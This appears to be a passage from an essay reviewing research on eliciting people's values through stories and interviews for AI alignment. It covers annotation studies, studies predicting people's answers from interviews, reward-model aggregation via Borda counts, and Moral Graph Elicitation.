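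Entropy ignores how far apart the labels are, so a split between "not harmful" and "clearly harmful" counts the same as a split between two neighbouring labels. The version of Krippendorff's alpha that Munir and colleagues used takes the distance into account:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha compares the disagreement between people who judged the same post with the chance level, which is the disagreement between labels paired at random across all posts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Disagreement was 88.9% of the chance level in the control group and 93.4% in the AXLE group. Munir and colleagues expected such low agreement because they chose posts that would divide people.

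The evidence that agreement (alpha) fell is weaker than the evidence that entropy rose. For the immigration posts, which had the most annotators, alpha rose slightly after the interviews, from .082 to .096. It fell from .103 to .001 for the religion posts and from .130 to .031 for the gender posts, but those comparisons had only 12 people per group.

### Did the stories inform people or hint at an answer?

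The interview may have raised harm ratings by reminding people of experiences that helped them see what a post implied. Alternatively, it may have acted as what psychologists call a demand characteristic, a cue to what the researchers were looking for. Someone who has just spent several minutes discussing identity and belonging may conclude that they are supposed to find harm.

Munir and colleagues accept that the harm ratings fit both explanations. Their main evidence against a hint is the rise in entropy, because a hint should push everyone towards the same answer. But a hint that only some people take can spread the labels out, raising both the average and the entropy, and both rose in the experiment. Suppose six of ten annotators would rate a post 2 and the other four would rate it 3. The average is 2.4 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If a hint moves three of the six up to 5, the average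 rises to 3.3 and the entropy to 1.57 bits.

The gender posts are better evidence that experience mattered. Their average harm rating barely changed (2.94 in the control group and 2.88 after the interviews), but the entropy of the ratings rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. The interviews seem to have moved people in opposite directions, which a hint to look for harm would not do. Some annotators also drew on their own background to explain why they found a post less harmful. However, this result comes from six posts and 24 people.

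For the religion posts, by contrast, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33, with little change in how much people disagreed. Before judging these posts, the AXLE group read a scene about a bakery that faced hostile reviews and a boycott for celebrating a minority religious holiday. The scene for the gender posts was more balanced, with some students describing discrimination against them and others complaining of reverse bias. So the scenes, rather than people's own stories, may have caused part of the change. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because everyone who told a story had also read a scene. A follow-up could have one group read only the scene and another tell a story about an unrelated subject.

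Two coders read 240 explanations that 24 participants gave for their labels. After the interviews, 50.8% of explanations drew on the annotator's own position, such as a personal episode, membership of a group or familiarity with a style of argument, compared with 20.8% in the control group. The share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 40.8% to 12.5%. But two of the 12 AXLE participants in this sample ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. They had apparently learned what sort of thing to write, so their explanations are not evidence that they read the posts differently.

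Participants often drew on experiences other than the one the researchers had recruited them for. Half had direct experience of the subject, such as having migrated, but this alone made no detectable difference to their harm ratings. Among those without it, the share of explanations that mentioned some aspect of their own background rose from 10.0% to 48.3% after the interviews. Some of them drew on their class or the region where they grew up to judge posts about gender. A form that recorded only their gender and sexuality would have missed this. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 crowd workers to reflect on their identity as they labelled, and also found that the parts of it that mattered changed with the task. The study was qualitative and had no control group, so it can't show how much the reflection changed the labels.

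AXLE's narratives were also not entirely the participants' own. The researchers checked 12 of them against the conversations, and five contained at least one thing the conversation didn't support. Half of the conversations produced mostly short, general answers. A participant who consulted such a narrative while labelling may have been applying the model's version of their experience.

Even if the hint explanation is wrong, more disagreement is not necessarily better, because confusion would also raise entropy. Munir and colleagues welcome the disagreement because they think posts like these have several legitimate readings, and a dataset should show how many people hold each one. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the increase, since the AXLE group wrote explanations as long as the control group's and spent about as much time on the labels. Retest consistency would be a stronger check.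 If the stories brought out stable differences between people, the same person should give much the same labels a week later.

### Environmental choices told as stories

A much older experiment tested whether a story helps people apply their values to a decision. In *Narrative valuation in a policy judgment context*, Satterfield, Slovic and Gregory (2000) gave people the same facts about salmon and hydroelectric dams as either a plain informational text or a story. According to *Narrative and Understanding* (2014), an OnFiction blog post about the experiment, 239 people from the University of Oregon community judged a policy of letting more water past the dams, which would help the salmon but reduce the power supply. Doubling the number of returning salmon would add $60 a year to a household's power costs, and a tenfold increase would add $360. The story's narrator had learned about the dams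 from a neighbour who was an engineer.

People who read the story were more aware of how cost, the salmon population, spirituality and the salmon's significance to the community bore on the decision, and they made better use of these values. The format did not determine how important people found each value. Satterfield and colleagues suggest that the story engaged people and made the technical information stand out. Among people with similar priorities, those who read the story took more account of what the policy would do, which is a form of context sensitivity.

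The experiment did not test narrative elicitation, though, because the researchers wrote the story and participants told none of their own. It offers more support for describing a choice vividly to raters than for collecting their memories. A developer collecting preference labels could try this by telling raters about the woman's confused father in some detail before showing them the two answers.

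In *In Search of Value Literacy* (2001), Satterfield had people do the writing. One task showed participants a photograph of a person in a forest and asked for a story about what that person was thinking and feeling. Some saw a lush old-growth forest and others a logged and burned site. Two coders then matched phrases in the stories to 25 kinds of environmental value. These are the numbers of people who mentioned four of them:

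| Value | Logged site (35 people) | Old-growth forest (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological sustainability | 13 | 1 |
| Recreation | 9 | 25 |
| Spiritual or philosophical value | 7 | 25 |
| Historical value | 3 | 13 |

The stories were very sensitive to context, but that context was a photograph the researcher had picked. Someone who used only the old-growth picture would have concluded that hardly anyone cared about sustainability. The participants presumably did not differ that much in what they valued, but each picture brought different values to mind.

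Disputes seemed to narrow what people wrote. In another task, 48 people had to decide whether to log a rare pine whose bark could treat cancer. They mentioned about two kinds of value each, compared with about three for the old-growth photograph, and 72% of their mentions concerned either ecological sustainability or the rights of people and nature. Similarly, if a chatbot asks Doreen about a painful decision, she may describe the two values that conflicted and say little about the rest of her life with her father. Satterfield did not include a group that answered direct questions, so the study can't show that stories bring out more values than an ordinary survey. Satterfield also points out that a policy analyst can't work out from a rich description of spiritual value what to put in a land management plan or what people would give up for that value. Satterfield suggests combining stories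 with more structured methods.

### Choices in a role-playing game

A researcher can put people in an invented situation and watch what they do, instead of asking about a past experience. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) proposed using role-playing games to build "moral profiles", written accounts of how a person handles moral choices. They tested the idea with ten people, only on the topic of digital privacy.

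The participants played as themselves in two groups, with a researcher describing the scenes and playing the other characters. Over eight scenarios, they tried to deal with an online scam. In one, an elderly concierge asked for help setting up an email account, and the players had to decide whether to spend time on it. The players kept diaries of what they did and why. Afterwards they discussed how the game compared with their own lives. GPT-4o then wrote a profile of each player from the diaries, the discussion and the researcher's notes.

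The game recorded things that a questionnaire might miss. One player knew the risks of sharing an email address but gave in to group pressure, and later wrote that this had been a mistake. However, people may take risks in a game that they would avoid in life. Another player shared an address to see what would happen next.

A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions about new situations, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer outside a café to get a discount. Using the profiles, GPT-4o predicted 81% of the answers correctly. It got 68% right when given the players' records and a description of the game, but neither the profiles nor instructions to interpret the records as an anthropologist would. With the records alone, it got 51%, which is close to chance.

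The players' records were nearly useless to the model on their own. Adding a description of the game improved its accuracy by 17 percentage points, and the profile and anthropological instructions added another 13. The 81% is hard to judge without the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by predicting the most common answer for everybody. If eight of the ten players had refused in each situation, a program that always predicted refusal would have been right 80% of the time. De Ninno and colleagues compared their profiles only with other set-ups of the same model, and did not test whether a short questionnaire about privacy would have predicted the answers as well.

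The approach worked poorly for a player with a background in law enforcement, who sounded confident about security during the game but deferred to the group in uncertain situations. On the questionnaire, this player was willing to scan the QR code without checking its source. The model correctly predicted only six of the player's ten answers, with or without the anthropological instructions. The profile had relied on the player's own account of their expertise, which nothing in the game had tested.

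### Can details from one situation carry over to the next?

Doreen's story involves a broken hip, an anaesthetic, a Sunday and a sister. The next carer's situation may involve none of these, so a sceptic can agree that stories are full of context but doubt that they help with new cases.

AXLE gives some support to this objection. Coders read 120 explanations from its storytelling participants and found no connection to the person's micro-narrative in 44.2% of them, although the posts were on the same subject and the person had reviewed the narrative shortly before. In 36.7%, the person applied a theme from the narrative to the post. Ten of the 12 participants wrote explanations of both kinds, so the same story was useful for some judgments and not for others. That may be reasonable, since a memory of being treated as a foreigner obviously bears on a post about keeping a town recognisable,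 but perhaps not on one about wages.

A developer can use a detail in other situations only if they know whether it affected the decision. If a story has six details that could each have been otherwise, there are 64 possible situations, and Doreen has described one. An interviewer could change one detail at a time by asking six what-if questions of the kind Cook asked parents in rural China. For example, the interviewer could ask whether Doreen would still have waited until Sunday if Jean had been away. If she says that his confusion mattered and the day of the week didn't, the developer can drop the detail about Sunday and keep the condition that he could take in the news.

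This shortcut fails when details matter only in combination. Doreen might have told him on the ward if he had been lucid and Jean had been there, but not if only one of these had been true. Changing one detail at a time would miss that, so the interviewer should also ask about a few combinations, or about another occasion when she chose differently. Her answers are still guesses about what she would have done.

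The same objection applies to preference labels, since each one concerns a single prompt. Developers address this by collecting thousands of labels on many different prompts, from which a reward model can learn which details usually matter to raters. That works well for common situations but badly for rare ones, and the model learns what matters to raters in general rather than to Doreen. Asking her what mattered could take far fewer cases, but developers would have to trust her explanation. Values cards use a similar idea. They leave out the anecdote and state what the person attended to, so that other people can consider it in other scenarios.

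The developer could, however, test Doreen's explanation by writing down the conditions she gave, using them to predict which answers she would prefer for ten new families, and then showing her the answers and asking her to choose. If these predictions were no better than predictions from other raters' labels, the developer would have learned more details of her father's illness without getting better at predicting her choices.

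## Do stories predict what a person will say or choose?

A story with plenty of context can still be a poor guide to what its teller will do next. To test this, researchers give a language model one kind of record about a person, such as an interview transcript or a set of survey answers, and ask it to predict other answers from that person that it hasn't seen. If the model is right more often with transcripts than with survey answers, the transcripts contain more of the information useful for prediction.

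An accuracy of 75% could be good or useless, depending on the majority baseline and on retest consistency. Suppose 70 of 100 carers say they would wait before telling a confused relative about a death, so the majority baseline is 70%, and 80% of the carers give the same answer two weeks later. One way to use both figures is:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − majority baseline) / (retest consistency − majority baseline)

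A model with 75% accuracy would close half the gap. A model could exceed retest consistency, though, because one that always predicted people's usual answers would be right more often than people give the same answer twice.

### Two-hour interviews and survey answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, ran this test with 1,052 American adults. They revised the study in 2026, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to make the predictions. Participants first talked with an AI voice interviewer for about two hours. They then answered the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' circumstances and opinions, completed a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

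The model had to predict each person's answers to 150 of the survey questions. Park and colleagues had dropped another 27 that nearly duplicated interview questions. When the record given to the model included survey answers, they removed the ones it had to predict.

| Record given to the model | Survey answers predicted correctly | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in games (0 to 1) |
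|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *Same most common or average answer for everybody* | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| *The person's own answers two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the survey questions, predictions from demographics closed about 5% of the gap between the majority baseline (predicting the most common answer for everyone) and retest consistency. Predictions from interviews and from survey answers each closed about half of the gap, and predictions from both together closed about two-thirds. The interview result looks stronger when its accuracy is divided by retest consistency, which gives 87%, but the majority baseline scores 75% on that measure.

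So the interviews were no better than survey answers, but they contained different information, because using both beat using either alone by more than three percentage points. Interviews led to better predictions about people's background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers led to better predictions about their attitudes. Survey answers were also quicker to collect, as the typical participant finished all the questionnaires, games and experiments in 55 minutes, less than half the length of the interview.

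It's hard to say how much of the benefit came from stories, because the interviewer asked people for their life story but also for their views on topics such as race in the United States. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the person's way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they removed a random 80% of each transcript, it was still 67.1%. The model therefore relied mostly on facts that could be listed, and a fairly short interview supplied many of them. Predictions from people's one-paragraph descriptions of their background and personality were no better than the majority baseline.

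Many of these facts had little to do with values. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. A model can make such predictions correctly from facts about a person's life, without any information about what matters to them.

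Other people's answers helped too. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers to the survey questions and tested it on the others. It reached 75.2% with interviews and survey answers, the best result in the study, and 62.2% with only demographics. Similarly, in the PRISM-X experiment, the model people liked best had learned from everybody's ratings as well as their own.

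### Choices with money at stake

The economic games included the dictator game, in which a person decides how much money to share with someone else, and games about trust and cooperation. Neither kind of record gave predictions that were clearly better than assuming that everybody made the average choice, and the small differences between records in the table could all be due to chance.

Predictions had less room to improve in the games than in the survey. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average, so predicting that each person would repeat their first choices would have lowered the error only from 0.28 to 0.21. The interviews and surveys did not lower it at all. One reason is that the model tended to pick the most profitable options more than real people did, and knowing more about a person did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal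 the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. The positive results are easier to trust because the researchers also reported a null result for the games, which does not help such a business.

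### Dilemmas after a one-hour interview

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) used interviews that were closer to narrative elicitation. An AI interviewer asked ten questions designed to draw out concrete stories about subjects such as fears, relationships and conflicts between values. It then asked three to five follow-up questions based on the person's answers. The 46 participants typed their answers, which took about an hour, and then responded to 25 dilemmas, such as how to respond to a friend who repeatedly cancels plans, or what to do about a suspect when there isn't enough evidence.

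On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 0.400 at predicting the responses when given the full transcript. It scored about the same when given only the ten main questions and answers (0.395) or a summary of the interview (0.388). It scored 0.392 when it had no information about the person and answered as an ordinary respondent would. Predicting the most common response among the other participants scored 0.407.

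With only 46 people, Su and colleagues can't rule out a small benefit from the full transcript. The 95% interval for the difference between the full transcript and no information runs from −2.4 to +4.1 percentage points, which excludes a gain close to the nine points that interviews added to demographics in the larger study. The baselines were also unstable. Among the first 20 people recruited, GPT-5 scored 0.427 without any information, compared with 0.358 for the majority baseline. Among the other 26, GPT-5 scored 0.365 and the majority baseline scored 0.426.

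Asking different follow-up questions did not improve GPT-5's predictions. The second group also answered four fixed questions. One asked them to name a rule they usually follow and describe a time they broke it, which seems like strong evidence of how someone handles a dilemma. GPT-5 often cited the answers to the fixed questions, but it scored 0.394 with them and 0.402 with the answers to the interviewer's own follow-ups.

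### What was missing from the transcripts?

GPT-5 may have failed because the transcripts lacked the evidence it needed, or because it used the evidence badly. To find out which, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the transcripts in two ways.

The first audit covered the 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. The auditor saw the transcript, the person's real choice, and GPT-5's prediction and reasoning. It first looked for a passage that should have led a careful reader to favour one option. If it found one, it checked whether GPT-5 had cited that passage. If so, the auditor decided whether GPT-5 went wrong by missing a connection between several parts of the interview or by misinterpreting a single passage.

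For 385 of the errors (85%), the auditor found no evidence that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. GPT-5 had overlooked evidence in 17 cases, missed a connection in 20 and misinterpreted a passage in 31. In 60% of the 385 cases, the transcript contained something related that didn't settle the choice. For example, if Doreen had said in an interview that she hates upsetting people, that would be related to the dilemma about the friend who cancels, but it wouldn't show whether she would talk to the friend or quietly stop inviting them.

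These figures also give a rough idea of how well a better model could do with the same transcripts. GPT-5 was right in 42% of these cases, compared with about 43% for the majority baseline. If a better model had corrected all 68 errors for which evidence existed, accuracy would have risen to 51%, which still leaves about half of the predictions wrong.

One weakness of the 85% figure is that the auditor knew the right answers. It found distinguishing evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of the wrong ones, which suggests that a passage looks more convincing when it points to the choice the person made. The auditor was also told to count evidence as absent if it supported GPT-5's wrong prediction, so the 85% includes misleading transcripts as well as those with nothing useful in them.

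In the second audit, the model saw only the transcripts and the dilemmas. It judged all 782 pairs of a person and a dilemma, and found relevant evidence in 52% of them. GPT-5's accuracy was almost the same with such evidence (43.1%) as without it (41.0%), so roughly half of its errors must have come from cases with relevant evidence. Most of this evidence was weak, and only nine of the 782 cases included an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma.

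Worse, the evidence in the transcripts often pointed to the wrong choice. The option it favoured matched the person's own choice 35% of the time, while guessing the most common choice would have been right in 48% of the same cases. A second model from another company repeated both audits with similar results, although no human checked the labels.

### Traits, decisions and the missing retest

Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". A trait is a general tendency, such as being anxious to please, whereas a decision policy would determine what a person does when pleasing one friend means letting down another. The same trait can fit several policies. Doreen's protectiveness, for example, could lead her to keep the news from her father or to make sure he heard it from her first.

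The evidence that the interviews captured traits is weaker than the evidence that they failed to predict decisions, and it comes mainly from the Myers–Briggs typology, which sorts people into 16 types. GPT-5 made two guesses at each participant's type. One of the guesses matched the self-reported type for 15 of the 46 people when GPT-5 was given only the answers to the ten main questions, and for 25 when it was also given the answers to the follow-ups. But the follow-ups barely improved its predictions of whether people were high or low on each of the Big Five traits, from 60.4% correct to 61.7%. The much larger study by Park and colleagues provides better evidence that interviews contain information about personality.

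Su and colleagues report no retest of the dilemmas, so we don't know how well any method could have predicted people's choices. If people would often choose differently a week later, even a perfect interview might not beat the majority baseline by much. The closest thing to a retest is five pairs of questions. Each pair posed the same trade-off, such as a smaller reward now against a larger one later, in two ways. Participants took the same stance in both versions only 32.6% of the time. Based on how the researchers matched options to stances, random picks would have matched about 29% of the time.

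This could mean that the participants had no settled views on the trade-offs, or that they did but the details of each version also mattered to them, as her father's confusion mattered to Doreen. Repeating the same questions a week later would help separate the two explanations. If people answered identical questions consistently but answered the two versions differently, that would show they were responding to the situation. In either case, knowing a person's general position on a trade-off would have been little help in predicting what they chose.

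### Do follow-up questions improve predictions?

A good interviewer asks about whatever the person has left vague. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with American homeowners that tested whether this improves predictions. An AI interviewer asked 139 people about replacing windows and doors and about a company that sells them, then asked follow-up questions. Another 154 people recorded spoken answers to fixed questions on the same topics. The paper calls the second format a questionnaire, but the main questions in it were also open-ended, so the experiment compares two kinds of interview and can't show whether stories predict better than rating scales.

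People who received the follow-ups spoke 952 words on average, compared with 609 for people asked only the fixed questions, and mentioned a wider range of customer needs. A model then predicted how each person would rate the company's advertisements from 1 to 5. The accuracy score was 1 minus a quarter of the average error, so 1 meant a perfect match and 0 the largest possible error. Accuracy was 0.743 with the follow-ups and 0.742 with the fixed questions. Predictions from demographics alone scored 0.731 and 0.726 in the two groups, respectively.

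The interviews therefore reduced the average error by only about 0.05 or 0.06 points on the five-point scale. Some of that gain may have come from questionnaires on traits such as price-consciousness, which the fuller records also included.

Deng and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding each person's response to one similar advertisement. In the group with the AI interviewer, accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787, which cut the average error by about another 0.18 points. The response consisted of five ratings and a short explanation, so the experiment doesn't show which part helped. The ratings may have helped only by showing whether a person tends to give high or low scores. That tendency doesn't affect rankings, and when the task was to rank three claims about a product, adding a similar ranking brought no clear improvement.

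Deng and colleagues also gave the model the person's own explanation of the choice it had to predict, although it would never have this explanation in practice. With the explanation and the response to the similar task, the model ordered about 81% of the pairs of claims correctly, compared with 67% from the interview alone. So people's stated reasons didn't fully determine their choices. This fits the psychological evidence that people can be wrong about their own motives, although a short explanation may also leave out reasons they do know.

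People often reacted to the advertisements with quick impressions, while the model's explanations on their behalf were more analytical, which may be part of the problem. Deng and colleagues suggest that interviews encourage people to reflect, which is useful for discovering what they need but less useful for predicting a quick reaction. Raters who choose between two chatbot answers in a few seconds may also be relying on quick impressions.

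### A month of casual conversation

People also reveal things about themselves in ordinary conversation. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted for about a month with a chatbot called Day about things like work, games and dinner plans. Day was instructed to behave like a curious friend, and its instructions did not mention values. A model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

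The model's scores for the 19 values correlated at about 0.58 with people's own scores. Its answers matched theirs exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. These results are hard to judge without knowing how well a single typical profile, used for everyone, would have done. If most participants rated caring for their friends above having power over people, a model could get a decent correlation by assuming that everyone did.

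Some of the errors occurred because participants hadn't talked directly about a topic. One participant had never mentioned national security, so the model predicted that he didn't value it and rated it 2 out of 6 for him, while he had rated it 5. After reading the model's reasoning, he began to doubt his own rating and said that he really didn't think about national security. Another participant had talked about meditation and expected the model to infer that he loved nature, but it did not.

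When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own survey answers. Some of the five who chose the model's chart had reasons to distrust the survey. One had misread several items, and another thought that Korean respondents like herself tend to choose answers in the middle.

Yun and colleagues also had a model answer questions in each participant's voice, including personal ones such as "What does love mean to you?". Participants rated how much the answers to these personal questions sounded like them, on a scale up to 6. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, compared with 4.62 for answers based on their survey scores and 3.70 for answers based on random values. On a question about wealth, the survey version did slightly better than the chat version. With 20 participants, the differences between chats and surveys could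 easily be due to chance. The ratings also reflected both what an answer said and how it was worded, and only the chats showed the model how a person writes. A stricter comparison would have included answers based on a different participant's chats, to check whether people recognised their own values or just a believable young person.

### Why did interviews help in one study and not another?

Interviews may predict attitudes but not decisions. In Park and colleagues' study, the same interviews with the same people improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in the games. The PRISM data are consistent with this, since personal information improved predictions of which AI answer a person would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points.

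But attitudes and decisions are not so clearly separate. Su and colleagues' dilemmas were also survey questions, about what people would do in imaginary situations, and interviews did not help predict the answers. How closely the interviews relate to the question also seems to matter. The two-hour interviews covered work, family, religion and politics, as does the General Social Survey, and they contained direct answers to about one in ten of its questions. The one-hour interviews contained an explicit statement about the situation in only about 1% of cases.

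Breadth is useful when the questions aren't known in advance. A two-hour life story has a fair chance of touching on any of 150 survey questions, but a much smaller chance of including the detail that decides a person's choice in a particular dilemma. To predict that choice, a response to one similar case may be more useful than a long conversation about something else, as it was for the advertisements. Doreen's account of the six days would probably help a model predict how she would answer another question about giving a sick person bad news, but there is no reason to expect it to help with a question about a friend who cancels dinner.

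This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies also differed in length, models, participants and the reliability of the answers. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behaviour in situations with the same structure as the decisions of interest, and they accept that such questions would need testing too. In a good experiment, each carer in one group would give a life story, an account of giving bad news, survey answers and a few choices between chatbot answers, spending the same time on each. Researchers would then compare how well each type of record predicted the carers' choices in new cases, and ask the carers to make those choices again two weeks later.

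Nobody has yet shown that a person's stories predict their decisions better than a survey does. In the strongest positive result, stories predicted answers as well as survey responses did, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The questions in that test were mostly about opinions and circumstances.

### Is prediction a good test of knowing someone's values?

A model can predict what a person will choose without capturing the value behind the choice, because different motives can lead to the same choice. For example, it may correctly predict that two carers would both wait before giving a confused relative bad news. One wants him to be able to understand it, and the other dreads the conversation. If his mind cleared, the first would tell him, while the second would look for another excuse to wait.

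The answers that researchers treat as correct can also be wrong. The participant who misread her questionnaire gave answers that would have made a model that understood her properly look wrong. In other cases, it isn't clear what the correct answer would be. One of Yun and colleagues' participants gave caring for nature 5 out of 6, and the model gave it 2. She thought there was some truth in the model's score, because she cared a lot about nature but did little for it. Marking the model wrong assumes that her values are what matters to her rather than how she lives.

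A failed prediction is just as ambiguous, because people may sincerely hold a value and not act on it when they are tired, short of money or under pressure from friends. The interviews may have recorded what participants cared about quite accurately and still been useless for predicting how much money they would keep in a game.

How serious this is depends on what the developer is building. An assistant that answers Doreen's messages for her needs to predict what she would do, and on current evidence it should check with her before making any choice that involves her values. A chatbot that advises other families needs to predict what she would recommend. From her story, a model might predict that she would say "not yet" again if another confused relative asked whether his brother had rung. That prediction might well be right, but those words still bother her, and she may not want a chatbot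 to suggest them to anyone else.

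## Can many people's stories be combined into one set of values?

A chatbot that advises thousands of families can't follow Doreen alone, and other carers would disagree with her about when to break bad news. When developers train a reward model on everyone's ratings, the training settles such disagreements automatically, so the developers may never decide how to settle them. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for combining people's own accounts of what matters to them, people instead judge which values are wiser.

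### How pooled ratings settle a disagreement

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the woman whose father is in hospital. Answer A advises her to wait until he is less confused, B advises her to tell him today, and C advises her to have a nurse tell him today. Of the raters, 55 rank the answers A, B, C. They would rather wait, but if he has to hear today, they want him to hear it from his daughter. The other 45 rank them B, C, A, because they think he should know today, whoever tells him. These are the results for each pair:

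| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55 | 45 |
| A and C | 55 | 45 |
| B and C | 100 | 0 |

A beats both of the others, yet a reward model trained on equal numbers of labels for each pair would give B the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives. Here it is which of the two groups a rater belongs to. They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula to such labels ranks the answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

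Borda count of an answer = average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer

With three answers, this gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. B gets 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145 points, A gets 55 × 2 = 110, and C gets 45. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the table gives B a score 0.53 higher than A's and C a score 0.99 lower than A's. The reward model would then predict that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do. This happens because the model can give each answer only one score, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

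B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. But if the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have won by 55 to 45. Including an answer that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of the other two wins. The proof also assumes unlimited labels and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. If some pairs come up more often, the winner can depend on that too.

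Borda counts also don't measure how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so their ratings train the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose the information leaves 80 students one point worse off each and the other 20 ten points better off each. Mentioning the grants has a net benefit of 120 points, but 80% of the labels favor leaving them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. But they also showed that if the variation between raters is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the Borda ranking does match the average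 benefit.

Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 who favour waiting falsely rank B last, A gets 110 points, C gets 100 and B gets 90, so A wins. If the other 45 respond by falsely ranking C above B, C wins with 145 points, although all 100 raters think B is better than C.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which half of the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half which was more harmless. They also used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on all the labels preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. One of the new models did so for 13.4% when it judged each answer by the bottom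 of its range, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower (66.2% compared with 68.2%).

A developer could use a model like this to see that people disagree about waiting, but somebody would still have to ask them to learn that some would change their minds if the father were lucid.

### From an interview to a values card

Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues built around a GPT-4 chatbot, starts by asking people what ChatGPT should consider when it answers a difficult question. People tend to reply with a rule or a slogan, and the chatbot has four ways to get from there to a value. It usually begins by asking what the person pays attention to when they make a choice based on the value they are describing. If they offer a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If they get stuck, it can ask for a personal story. If they can't think of one, it can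 ask what somebody they admire would pay attention to.

Doreen might begin with "Don't tell him till he's ready" and then, when the chatbot asked for a story, describe the six days. It would ask what she had been looking out for, and check that each thing mattered to her for its own sake. A second set of instructions would then turn her answers into a values card, with a title, a one-line summary and a list such as this:

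- **MOMENTS** when he is clear-headed enough to take in the news
- **PEOPLE** who can stay with him after he hears it
- **CHANCES** for him to ask questions and be angry

She could ask for changes until she was satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer such lists to single words because people who say they value honesty may attend to different things. One of their example cards for honesty is about the strength of the evidence for a claim, and another is about whether the speaker's words feel true to who they are.

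Values are first combined before anyone votes. When a new card resembles an existing one, a language model checks whether both express the same value. If they do, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. When asked later, 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well. This suggests many people share values at this level of detail, but it could also mean people readily accept a pleasant description written for somebody else. Showing some participants a card chosen at random would help distinguish between these explanations.

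### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord and colleagues did not count votes for each card because, they argue, values depend on context and improve as people learn. In a 2024 talk, Klingefjord said that averaging would keep the "fat middle of wisdom" and lose its forward edge. An average can also represent a position that nobody holds, as with triads.

 

Participants therefore judge whether one value is wiser than another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. By Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, Doreen would consider a new value wiser than her old one if, once she had learned to choose by it, she no longer needed the old one in that context. The new value might clarify what had really mattered about the old one, or balance it with something else she cared about.

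This is hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes a short story about an invented person who moves from one value to the other. It first identifies what both values are really about, then what the person has understood, and then how each item on the old card has changed. In one story from the trial, a parent moves from inspiring discipline in a child to igniting curiosity, after realising that curiosity can do more for the child's growth and sense of achievement. Each participant reads three such stories and is asked whether the person became wiser, with yes, no and not sure as the possible answers.

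If enough people say yes, the two cards get a link, which points to the wiser value. The cards and links together make up the moral graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report *OpenAI x DFT*, the first on the trial, describes a strict rule that drops a link if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are too scattered. The 2024 paper describes a link as needing only a majority.

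To find the winning values for each context, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A page scores well if other high-scoring pages link to it, and in the same way a value scores well if people judged it wiser than other high-scoring values. In its standard form, the score is:

score(v) = (1 − d) / N + d × sum of (score(u) / number of links leaving u)

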